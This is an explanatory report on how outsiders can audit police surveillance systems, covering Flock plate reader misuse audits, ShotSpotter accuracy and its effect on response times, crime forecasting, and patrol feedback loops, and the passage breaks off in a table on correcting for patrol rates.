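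In November 2026, Atlanta announced that police had reviewed 115,578 searches from that year and flagged 79, or 0.07 percent, for investigation. KISS 104 FM's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* reports the department's conclusion that the other 99.93 percent complied with policy and training. City leaders pointed out to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a flag doesn't necessarily mean an officer broke a rule, but a search could also have been improper without being flagged.

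Atlanta police were still investigating the 79 flagged searches when 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported the audit's results on November 18, and they expected to finish within 60 days. Until they do, the searches are neither confirmed as misuse nor cleared. Police in Lynn, Massachusetts, have completed a similar follow-up. They put three officers on leave after finding irregularities in an audit in August 2026. One officer resigned and the other two were disciplined, according to Boston 25 News' *Lynn police officer resigns following investigation into Flock camera system* (2026).

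### Flock's Audit Assistance

Reading logs by hand is slow, so Flock launched a tool called Audit Assistance in April 2026. According to Security Systems News, it looks for searches that fall outside an agency's typical usage and refers them to an administrator. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) gives the example of an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers.

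About a third of Flock's police customers turned the tool on voluntarily. In August 2026, Flock announced that all its police customers must use it by the end of the year. Flock is also adding an automatic lockout, which will suspend a user whose activity meets set criteria until an administrator reviews the activity. Officers will also have to enter a case number for every search. They can skip this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

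The tool has helped to find real misuse. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies, whom his office arrested that August on charges that included stalking. Audits in other places have led to similar cases, some of which are still only accusations:

| Whose account | Searches | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee officer | 179 for two plates in two months | A victim checked published logs |
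| Milwaukee detective | 20 for two people | The victims came forward |
| Investigator for a Georgia district attorney | More than 60 in three weeks | A sheriff's office audited its accounts |
| Dispatch supervisor in Conyers, Georgia | More than 30 between April and July | An audit |
| Savannah, Georgia, officer | 983 for 97 plates | An audit flagged unusually high use |

The figures for the investigator and the dispatch supervisor come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). All three cases found by audits involved at least 30 searches. Five cases are too few to show that audits miss misuse involving fewer searches, but such misuse does occur. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists an investigator in Hall County, Georgia, whose employer fired him over at least four searches.

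The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. In May 2026, Flock's spokesman told FOX6 that there had been fewer than 15 misuse cases among the platform's 140,000 users. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that by August, The Washington Post had found nearly 50 instances of officers charged with or accused of misuse. Flock and the newspaper may have counted different things, but such a large increase in three months suggests that much of the misuse had gone unnoticed.

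Flock cites the growing number of officers caught as a sign that the tool works. The ACLU (2026) objects that nobody has independently evaluated it, and that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent. The arrests show that the tool catches some misuse, but the ACLU is right that we can't infer from them how much it misses.

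### How many flags are right?

Even a very good tool will produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose officers in Eastmere run 100,000 searches a year, of which 100 are improper. A tool that flags 90 percent of the improper searches and 1 percent of the proper ones would flag 90 improper searches and 999 proper ones.

| | Searches | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 100 | 90 | 10 |
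| Proper | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8 percent. If *m* is the share of searches that are improper, *c* the share of improper searches that the tool flags, and *f* the share of proper searches that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Because proper searches vastly outnumber improper ones, *f* matters most. If Eastmere reduced *f* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent without missing more misuse, almost half of the flagged searches would be misuse.

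An 8 percent success rate is still very useful to an auditor. A random sample of 1,089 entries would be expected to contain about one improper search, while the tool's 1,089 flags include 90. But a flag would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, and the low success rate makes the automatic lockout risky. If every flag suspended an account, 999 of the flags could interrupt officers who were doing their jobs, perhaps while they were looking for an abducted child. The actual number of lockouts would be lower, since many flags would concern the same few officers, and Flock could also reduce the risk by requiring stronger evidence for a lockout than for a flag.

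This arithmetic also helps assess departments that report no misuse. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals* reports that police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 flagged searches and found all of them legitimate. If an average of 8 percent of flagged searches were misuse, about 6 percent of batches of 32 would contain none, and the chance would be higher in a department whose officers rarely abuse the system. The result is therefore plausible, but it would be more convincing if the police had explained why the searches were flagged or if someone else had reviewed them.

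Suspicion of misuse can be wrong even when an officer seems to have a motive. A police sergeant near Atlanta was accused of using Flock cameras to catch a partner's ex, whom police had arrested for drunk driving. Investigators found that the sergeant had not misused the system, and he returned to work (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta cop didn’t misuse Flock cameras*, 2026).

Atlanta flagged far fewer searches than Eastmere's tool would. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, Atlanta's police would have had more than 1,100 flags to review, not 79. Either their method was much more selective, or somebody had already discarded the less promising flags. A selective method saves time, but it can also miss more misuse.

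### What a random sample can show

An auditor can also pick searches at random and check each one against police records. Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, the city's civilian oversight body, said it would do this in 2026, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Flock camera use questions; MPD updates policy*. A random sample avoids the main weakness of a flagging tool, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what misuse looks like.

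However, a sample with no misuse in it does not show that misuse is absent. Suppose Eastmere's auditor checks 300 random searches and finds none that were improper. If 1 percent of all searches were improper, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. In a city with as many searches as Atlanta, a 1 percent rate would mean more than 1,100 improper searches a year.

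If a sample of searches contains no misuse, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the misuse rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 searches with no misuse.

Random samples are also bad at catching one officer's repeated misuse. If 124 of Eastmere's 100,000 searches came from an officer tracking his girlfriend, a sample of 300 would have only about a 31 percent chance of including any of them. Even then, the auditor would probably see only one of the 124, marked "investigation." Sorting the whole log by officer and plate would reveal the pattern.

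Sampling the unflagged searches won't answer the ACLU's question either. In the Eastmere example, the tool missed 10 improper searches among the 98,911 it didn't flag, so a sample of 300 would have about a 3 percent chance of including one. It would be more practical for an evaluator to plant searches, as an auditor might plant false face matches. Selected officers could track the cars of volunteers, using both obvious and careful methods, without the knowledge of the administrators who review the flags. The evaluator could then count how many of those officers the tool caught.

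Victims' complaints offer an easier way to test how much misuse Audit Assistance catches. If victims exposed ten officers at agencies that already used the tool, and it had flagged four of them beforehand, its estimated detection rate would be 40 percent. That estimate could be too high, because victims may be more likely to notice heavy tracking, which is also the easiest kind for the tool to flag.

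### What the log can't show

Flock's software has accepted meaningless reasons for searches. Fresnoland reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained logs in which officers had entered "lmao" or "haha." Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 to block impermissible searches, but according to the ACLU, officers found that it accepted "hehehe." Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of offenses. The menu makes the logged reasons easier to count, but officers can still select a false one.

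Case numbers are better because an auditor can look them up, but an officer can enter the number of a real case that has nothing to do with the plate. To catch that, the auditor has to open the case file and see whether it explains the search, which takes far longer than checking that the field isn't empty. Some departments have struggled with more basic parts of an audit. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) found missing or late data in the Austin police's reviews of their own plate readers.

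When people share an account, the search log can show the wrong user. The Savannah officer in the table above had given her login to her husband, an ICE officer. He used it to look for people his agency wanted, although Savannah's police did not share their plate data with ICE. The audit trail identified her as the user, according to Police1's *Ga. officer fired for sharing ALPR access with ICE officer husband*. The department caught this only because the account's use was unusually high, so a few searches a week might have gone unnoticed.

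This case also casts some doubt on network audits. South Carolina accounted for 788 of the 983 searches, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. A city there that checked its network log for federal agencies would have seen these searches listed only under a Savannah police officer's login.

Accounts can also stay active after their users leave the job. The Georgia investigator in the table had once worked for the Effingham County Sheriff's Office and still had access to its Flock account, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former Ogeechee Circuit District Attorney’s Office Investigator for Stalking* (2026). An auditor could find such accounts by comparing the list of users with the payroll, without reading any searches.

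The value of an audit also depends on who conducts it. In Milwaukee, a detective whom the police had assigned to investigate misuse is now accused of misuse. Palo Alto wanted its city auditor to review its Flock cameras, but the consulting firm that does the auditor's work also had Flock as a client and withdrew. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who studies plate readers, told Fresnoland that neither the department nor the vendor should perform the audit.

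Even an honest auditor with a perfect log can measure compliance only against the existing rules. The Savannah officer lost her job over the login, and investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's plate reader law, which lets police share data with federal agencies for law enforcement purposes. If the department had given her husband his own account, the same 983 searches might have counted as compliant. Atlanta's 99.93 percent figure has a similar weakness. The police announced it along with changes that included a clearer definition of when officers may use plate readers, so the earlier policy may have been vague enough to make compliance easy.

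### When the mix of reasons changes

Function creep may not involve a single search that looks wrong. It can still be visible in the log as a whole, because the mix of stated reasons changes. Over three years, the log of Eastmere's plate readers, which the council approved only for finding stolen cars, might look like this:

| Stated reason | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen car | 9,000 (90%) | 9,100 (70%) | 9,000 (50%) |
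| Robbery or other violent crime | 500 (5%) | 2,600 (20%) | 4,500 (25%) |
| School residency | 0 | 0 | 180 (1%) |
| "Investigation" or blank | 500 (5%) | 1,300 (10%) | 4,320 (24%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 13,000 | 18,000 |

The number of searches for stolen cars has barely changed, while total use has almost doubled. By the third year, half of all searches are for something the council never approved or for no identifiable purpose. The residency checks are the most obvious departure from the approved uses, but the increase in vague reasons may matter more, because they could conceal other new uses. The council might be happy to approve the robbery searches if the police asked, and the figures in the table are a reason to discuss it.

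The auditor should compare each year's searches with the first year's, or with the approved purpose, because monthly changes may be too small to notice. A tool that flags departures from an agency's typical usage could miss gradual change. If it calculated "typical" from recent searches, a new use would stop looking unusual once enough officers had adopted it.

Totals can also hide changes over time. Columbus's figure of 15,577 covers more than two and a half years and two presidencies. Monthly counts for each agency would show whether immigration-related searches rose after the federal government changed its enforcement policy.

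Outsiders have done some of this work using logs that agencies released. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that local police were running Flock searches for ICE, which had no contract with the company. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) relied on a log the outlet requested under Georgia's open records law. The log showed that people with Atlanta police accounts had searched thousands of cameras for immigrants in March 2025.

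The outlet asked the police about two of the stated reasons, including "ERO assist." (ERO is the branch of ICE that carries out deportations.) The department replied that it had searched for both terms and found no results. The outlet acknowledges that it had misstated the other term, which could explain why the police didn't find it, but not why they didn't find "ERO assist." Atlanta's 2026 audit can't resolve the discrepancy, because it covered only searches from that year.

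## How can an outsider test whether a system achieves its purpose?

To test whether a system achieves its purpose, an auditor, researcher or reporter has to compare its results with outside evidence, such as shell casings, hospital records or data from a district that never had the system. A search log isn't enough, because it records how officers used the system, not whether anyone was safer as a result. Police can follow every rule about a system and still get nothing useful from it.

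The comparison an outsider needs depends on whether they are testing detection, response or purpose. A detection test checks whether the device or software picks up what it is supposed to. A response test checks whether police act differently because of it. A purpose test checks whether that change in police work achieves what the public body approved the system for.

| | Detection | Response | Purpose |
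|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors | Did someone fire a gun? | Do officers reach shootings sooner? | Are fewer people shot, or do fewer of them die? |
| Crime forecasts | Do crimes occur where the software predicts? | Do patrols go there? | Does crime fall? |
| Plate readers | Did the camera read the plate correctly? | Do officers stop the car or follow up the lead? | Are fewer cars stolen, or more crimes solved? |

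A system can detect incidents well without achieving its purpose. Suppose Eastmere's sensors pick up 95 percent of all gunfire and officers arrive 90 seconds sooner than before. The gunman has usually left by then, and most shots hit nobody, so the number of people shot stays the same. Meanwhile, the officers looking for casings are late to a stabbing across town. If the city judges the system only by its detection rate, this is proxy failure, even though the rate is accurate.

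### Is it gunfire?

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, is the best-studied gunshot detector. Its software flags bangs that resemble gunfire, and a company employee listens to each recording. If the employee also thinks it is gunfire, police get an alert, usually within a minute. The company reported 97 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) says that nobody had independently tested that figure.

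Auditors have mostly had to rely on what officers found when they arrived. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers reported crimes that probably involved a gun for 4,556 of them (9.1 percent), including 242 murders and 1,131 aggravated batteries with a handgun. They closed 29,480 alerts under a catch-all code for "other police service," and another 8,346 had no recorded outcome.

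The 9.1 percent figure is probably a little low. It counts alerts with blank outcomes as failures, and leaving them out raises the share to 10.9 percent. The investigators also kept alerts tagged as duplicates, so two alerts about one shooting could count as one success and one failure. They did not present the figure as an error rate. The digital rights group EFF (2021) quoted the deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, as saying the report was "not about technological accuracy."

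The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* used a broader definition of success and got similar results. It counted an alert as confirmed if police found a victim, a witness, a weapon, ballistic evidence or video, or if someone had also called 911 about the shooting. In the eight months sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940.

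The police replied that an alert without evidence may still have been real gunfire, and that later investigation may confirm it. They have a good point, because revolvers don't eject their casings, people pick casings up, and a bullet that hits nobody may land where no officer will look. SoundThinking also said the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive.

But the reply doesn't show that the alerts were right. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police found that 47 had another cause, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm or rule out 771. So between 13 percent (if all 771 were false) and 95 percent (if all were real) of the alerts were right. The records can't narrow that range, and the department doesn't track whether officers later confirm an alert.

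SoundThinking also cites a Brookings Institution study, which found that only about 12 percent of gunfire leads to a 911 call. If so, most gunfire would leave little trace in police records. However, the study used ShotSpotter's own alerts to measure gunfire, so it assumes that the alerts are accurate and can't be used to prove it. If half of those alerts were really fireworks, for example, the share of gunfire that people reported would be closer to 24 percent.

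A better test would apply the same standard to 911 calls. Officers who respond to a caller's report of shots also look for casings and witnesses. If they confirmed 13 percent of those reports too, the sensors would be about as reliable as residents, but if they confirmed 40 percent, the sensors would look much worse. Comparisons between cities are less helpful because each city sets its own definition of "confirmed."

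### A contract that rewards false alarms

New York's contract measured detection in a way that made false alarms look like successes. It required the system to score at least 90 percent on this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In January 2022, ShotSpotter sent police 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and dismissed two as something else, so its score was 102 / 122, or 84 percent. If it had also sent 80 alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 182 / 202, or 90 percent, enough to meet the target. The company could owe the city two weeks' fees for a borough where it kept missing the target, but it owed nothing for a false alert. The Comptroller's office later said, in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, that this gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

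There is no evidence that the company did so deliberately. The contract score rose above 90 percent in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023, while the share of confirmed alerts was lower than in the two months sampled from 2022. We would expect this if the company's reviewers had become quicker to send alerts. But those two months were July and September, and summer differs from winter in many ways, so the auditors' figures can't show whether they had.

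Missed shootings are easier to count, at least when police learn of them some other way. Oakland's police counted them for 2025 in a report included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). Police identified 595 shootings, 534 of them inside the coverage area of the city's gunshot detection system. The system sent no alert for 181 of those 534, or about a third. According to the city's impact report, it detects "virtually all gunshots in a coverage area."

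The police department's own figure is 8 percent. The department set aside the missed shootings for which police had no casings, those that fell on holidays, and those with "environmental factors" that the report doesn't explain. It then divided the remaining 45 by all 595 shootings. Some of these exclusions may be reasonable, but the department removed cases only from the missed shootings, not from the total. If it excludes missed shootings without casings, it should also exclude detected shootings without casings. Setting aside a missed shooting for lack of casings is also odd because police elsewhere argue that an alert without casings may be real.

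A controlled test avoids some of these problems, because the testers know when someone fired. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) reports tests in which Pittsburgh police fired live rounds, although ShotSpotter employees who owned part of the company wrote the paper. Live fire can show how many shots the sensors miss and how precisely they locate the rest. To measure false alarms, the testers would also have to set off fireworks without telling the company's reviewers. A city could also ask independent experts to listen to a random sample of recordings, including ones the company had dismissed.

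### Do officers arrive sooner?

Most studies have found that police reach gunfire faster with the sensors, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what the alerts are compared with. In publicly available New York data, police appeared to reach ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than all critical 911 calls, which included burglaries and robberies. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about shots fired outdoors, the advantage was 1 minute 38 seconds (3 minutes 50 seconds for alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds for calls).

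The police objected that the timing of a 911 call starts only when someone dials. The objection is fair, since people may hesitate or take cover first. Criminologist Eric Piza and his colleagues measured this delay in Kansas City, where alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* includes that figure and also lists gains of about a minute in Durham and Winston-Salem, North Carolina.

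In Chicago police data, the average advantage was about 2.4 minutes. A researcher told South Side Weekly that he could not judge that average without knowing how often officers had failed to press the button that records their arrival, or whether a few extreme cases had distorted it. If officers forget to press the button more often on one type of call, the average could favor that type.

The sensors also send police to gunfire that nobody reports. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no matching 911 call, and police might not have come without the sensors. But the sensors may also be why some gunfire goes unreported, because residents who know about the microphones may stop calling. An evaluation in St. Louis found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30 percent after the city installed sensors, and Pittsburgh's controller reported a drop of 50 percent. SoundThinking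 concludes that the sensors are now the only source for half of the incidents that used to generate a call, but the sensors may have partly created that dependence.

Alerts can also affect how police treat people who have nothing to do with a particular shot. Chicago's investigators read a sample of 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for their actions. One officer cited "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" to explain why a heavy object in a man's pocket might be a gun. The officers found no weapon. Ten reports can't establish how common this is, but they show police using alerts to judge how dangerous a neighborhood is, which looks more like function creep than a response to gunfire.

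Outsiders can observe some of the police response without police records. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) searched transcripts of police radio for the word "ShotSpotter," and cities with active contracts stood out clearly from those without. Counting these mentions over time might show a city that officers had stopped paying attention to alerts, but it wouldn't explain why.

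### The effect on other emergencies

New York's auditors estimated that police spent 427 hours in June 2023 on gunshot alerts they did not confirm. The department replied that it doesn't pay overtime for this, because officers already on patrol respond. But those officers might have answered other calls instead of looking for casings.

To find out what this costs, we need to know how quickly police would have answered other calls without the sensors. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use a comparison group, which is a similar set of places or people without the system. Suppose the west side of Eastmere gets sensors and the east side doesn't:

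| Average time to reach an urgent 911 call | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West side (sensors installed) | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | +3 |
| East side (no sensors) | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | +1 |

The east side got slower too, perhaps because officers had retired, so a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the sensors caused all three minutes of the slowdown. Subtracting the east side's change gives an estimated effect of two minutes. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the sensors, times on both sides would have changed by the same amount, though they need not have started at the same level.

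Topper and Ferrazares used this method in Chicago, which installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The districts got it at different times, so those that already had it could be compared with those still waiting and with the ten that never got it. The staggered rollout also makes a coincidence less likely, because anything else that slowed the police down would have had to reach each district at about the same time as the sensors.

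The journal version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), reports the effect on calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer, officers took 13 percent longer to arrive, and an arrest became 9 percent less likely. In the 2024 draft, which covered all of the most urgent 911 calls, officers were dispatched about one minute later and arrived about two minutes later. About 3 percent of those calls led to an arrest, so a 9 percent drop would mean roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

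The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which supports the researchers' explanation that the alerts were taking up officers' time. The researchers also found that two other changes from around the same time, body cameras and district control rooms with new forecasting software, did not explain the delays.

The study has some weaknesses. About 45 percent of the arrival times were missing, so the dispatch delay is the more reliable result. In the draft, the results did not hold when the researchers left out the ten districts that never had sensors, so the finding relies on comparing Chicago's most violent districts with calmer ones. However, response times in the two groups had followed similar trends before the sensors were installed. The study is still much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, which is what cities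 usually have.

### Turning the sensors off

Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024, which gave researchers a second chance to measure its effect. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, found that police afterward responded to the most serious 911 calls about four minutes faster in the areas that had lost their sensors, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

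SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, criticized this analysis in detail. He is clearly right that response times also improved by about two minutes in areas that never had sensors, so only the remaining 2.2 minutes of the improvement could be due to the shutdown.

He also objected that Vargas compared six months that were mostly summer with six that were mostly winter. A comparison group removes any seasonal change that affects both groups equally, but summer activity may rise more in violent areas than in quiet ones. In Clark's monthly figures, the large gap between the two groups appeared only in December, three months after the shutdown. Comparing that winter with the previous one would help show whether the season explains the gap. Clark says this comparison would show almost no effect, but he doesn't give the numbers. Anyone could check, because the UChicago Justice Project,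 which Vargas leads, has posted its data and code.

Clark's complaint that the analysis left out calls about gunshots is weaker. If the question is whether the alerts kept officers from other emergencies, calls about those emergencies are the right ones to study. Leaving out gunshot calls would be a serious flaw in an analysis of whether the sensors did more good than harm, because some shooting victims may now wait longer for help.

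Installing the sensors seems to have delayed officers' arrival by about two minutes, and removing them seems to have sped it up by about as much. The removal study is too weak to rely on alone, but the similar estimates make the earlier result somewhat more believable. Chicago's politicians have used the study mostly to argue against each other. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes a council committee that met to discuss it but lost its quorum.

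The crime figures after the shutdown show why a headline number needs a comparison. WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025) reports that violent crime in the former ShotSpotter areas fell 17.8 percent in the first half of 2025. Violent crime fell almost as much in the city as a whole, by 17.7 percent. Homicides fell 37.5 percent in those areas and 30 percent citywide. These figures are evidence against the warnings that crime would surge without ShotSpotter, but they don't show that removing it made anyone safer.

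### Fewer shootings or fewer deaths?

Whether ShotSpotter achieves its purpose depends on who defines that purpose. SoundThinking says the system is meant to detect unreported gunfire and get help to the scene faster, so the company can show success with evidence about detection and response. Chicago's police order made the system part of a strategy to reduce gang violence, so under that order faster arrivals matter only if they lead to less violence.

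The evidence that ShotSpotter reduces violence is poor. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun crime victims, gun arrests or the share of gun crimes that police solved. A study of 68 large counties between 1999 and 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offenses. Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter* (2024) summarizes Piza's research in Chicago and Kansas City, which found that police arrived faster and recovered more evidence, but arrests did not increase and gun crime did not fall.

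An exception is Winston-Salem, where Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner reported 24 percent fewer aggravated assaults and homicides in the area with sensors. Mares had also co-written the St. Louis study, which found no significant reduction in crime. One city's result could be due to chance or to how that city used the alerts, so the study is worth repeating elsewhere before anyone attributes the drop to the technology.

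There is better evidence that the sensors save people who have already been shot. Researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Neighborhoods on the two sides should be fairly similar, so this comparison is fairer than one between the South Side and the whole city. Victims on the side with sensors were about 4 percentage points less likely to die, and the overall death rate was 17 percent. For the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved.

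This is the strongest argument for the system, and critics who cite only the share of confirmed alerts don't address it. But the researchers published it as a newspaper op-ed and put the chance that the system saves that many lives at about three in four, well below the confidence scientists usually want. The argument is consistent with the finding of no change in gun violence, because the same number of people could be shot while more of them survive.

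The estimate also doesn't include people harmed by slower responses to other calls. Topper and Ferrazares found that police dispatches for medical emergencies were delayed by nearly a minute. Nobody seems to have added up both effects. A city could try to do this by comparing deaths from all emergencies, including heart attacks and stabbings, in districts with and without sensors.

### Crime forecasts

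Crime forecasts are harder to test than gunshot alerts, because a police patrol can prevent the predicted crime and make a correct forecast look wrong. In 2023, the news site The Markup avoided this problem by using forecasts for places that police had not patrolled. Its reporters compared 23,631 forecasts made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with the crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched, or less than half a percent.

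This result was damaging, but it needed a baseline, because the chance of a burglary on any one block during any one shift is tiny. If blocks chosen at random would have matched 0.1 percent of the time, the software was about four times better than chance but still of little use for deciding where to send a car. A more practical baseline would be a map of last year's burglaries, which costs almost nothing. Reported crime is also an imperfect measure of actual crime, because of the feedback loop between patrols and records.

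A forecast can't reduce crime if officers ignore it. According to Topper and Ferrazares, researchers found that forecasting software in Chicago changed patrols in only two districts. If crime stayed the same in the other districts, we couldn't tell from that whether the forecasts were accurate. Topper and Ferrazares also cite studies that found benefits from forecasting, so the Plainfield case doesn't prove that forecasting can never work.

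In 2019, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general reported that he could not tell from the department's data whether its forecasting software had reduced crime. The department had used the software for years without keeping the records needed to show whether it worked. It stopped using the software in 2020, citing the cost. The software's maker, PredPol, had also supplied Plainfield. The company later changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took on its engineers and some of its technology.

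### Plate readers

Police usually defend license plate readers with counts of solved cases. According to Fresnoland, Fresno's police chief said in November 2026 that Flock's cameras had helped solve 42 of 128 shootings and 16 of 25 murders between January and October. The plate data may well have been decisive in some of these cases.

However, the figures don't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Murder detectives use every source they can, including phone records, witnesses and private cameras. Suppose Eastmere's police solved 15 of 25 murders in the year before they got plate readers and 15 of 25 in the year after. If they searched plate data in every case, they could truthfully say that the readers had helped solve 15 murders, although that number had not changed. To learn what the readers added, an outsider would need the share of cases solved before police got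 them, and the same figures for similar cities without them.

Critics also use a misleading number, the share of scans that lead to an arrest. If Eastmere's cameras record 50 million plates in a year and police make 200 arrests, that is one arrest per 250,000 scans. This matters for privacy because it shows how many records police collect about people who did nothing wrong, but it is a poor measure of effectiveness. Adding a camera on a busy highway would lower the share even if it helped police catch more thieves.

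The best evidence so far concerns car theft. Ian Adams, the criminologist who wants audits to be independent, co-wrote a working paper that attributes an 11 percent fall in vehicle theft to Flock's cameras. Other researchers have not yet reviewed it. Adams told Fresnoland that police also recover cars faster and arrest more of the thieves. But he said no study has yet confirmed that plate readers help solve violent crimes, a claim some agencies are "damn near religious" about.

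A council has some reason to think that plate readers serve their purpose if it approved them to find stolen cars, but not yet if it approved them to solve murders. A lack of studies is not evidence that the cameras fail, however. Even for car theft, a city should check whether thieves moved to neighborhoods without cameras.

A city can create its own comparison group if it plans the test before installing the system. The most reliable way is random assignment, in which a lottery decides who gets the system first. Suppose Eastmere has 20 neighborhoods and can equip only ten with cameras in the first year, leaving the other ten for the next. If the police choose the ten with the most car theft, thefts there may fall simply because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. If the city draws the ten by lot, neither the police's choices nor the neighborhoods' past can explain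 a difference in theft between the two groups, except by chance.

A lottery is harder to defend for gunshot sensors, because residents of a violent district could reasonably ask why they have to wait. The city could limit the lottery to districts with similar amounts of gunfire. It would still have only a few districts to compare, so it might not detect a small benefit.

The council should also decide before the draw which outcome it will use to judge the cameras. If it waits and looks through 12 unrelated types of crime, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a misleading change, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will.

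## How can drift be measured while a system is running?

A lottery like Eastmere's can show whether cameras reduced car theft in the year of the test, but not whether they still do two years later, after the vendor has updated the software and thieves have changed their habits. To find out, a city has to keep measuring while the system runs, usually with records that the police produce anyway. Those records can mislead because the system may have influenced them. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in crime forecasting.

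### The feedback loop

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for the problem in Oakland, California. Drug arrests there in 2010 clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. Yet estimates based on a national health survey put drug use at a similar rate almost everywhere in Oakland. The researchers ran PredPol's published forecasting algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

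They then simulated what would happen if officers found 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and the rest kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation does not show that patrols actually find more crime. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

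In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn model from probability theory to analyze the problem mathematically. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that color. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of the same color goes in. The area with more recorded crimes is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only patrols can add records.

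Suppose the officer has a 10 percent chance of seeing a crime on a day in A and an 11 percent chance on a day in B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11 days out of every 21, or 52.4 percent. The urn doesn't stop there:

| B's share of existing records | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

If B's share is 60 percent, for example, B yields 0.60 × 0.11 = 0.066 crimes a day and A yields 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040, so B supplies 62.3 percent of the new records. Whatever B's share is, the new records raise it slightly, until the officer never goes to A.

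With such similar crime rates, this would take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 records, the urn has to grow about 1,500-fold before B's share reaches two-thirds. The loop works much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, as PredPol's did. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two Oakland areas and giving each ball a 1 percent chance of removal per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the whole force came to be sent to the first area, although the crime rates justified sending only 56.7 percent of it there.

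If the two areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on the starting records and on luck. If each area starts with one record, every split is equally likely, and the department would never learn that the rates are the same.

### Correcting for patrols

The remedy is to give each discovery less weight the more often police patrol the place where they made it. Suppose the urn already sends the officer to B on 90 percent of days. This is what the department would record over 1,000 days:

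| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 100 | 900 |
| Crimes the officer sees | 10 | 99 |
| Share of raw records | 9% | 91% |
| Crimes divided by patrol rate | 10 / 0.1 = 100 | 99 / 0.9 = 110 |
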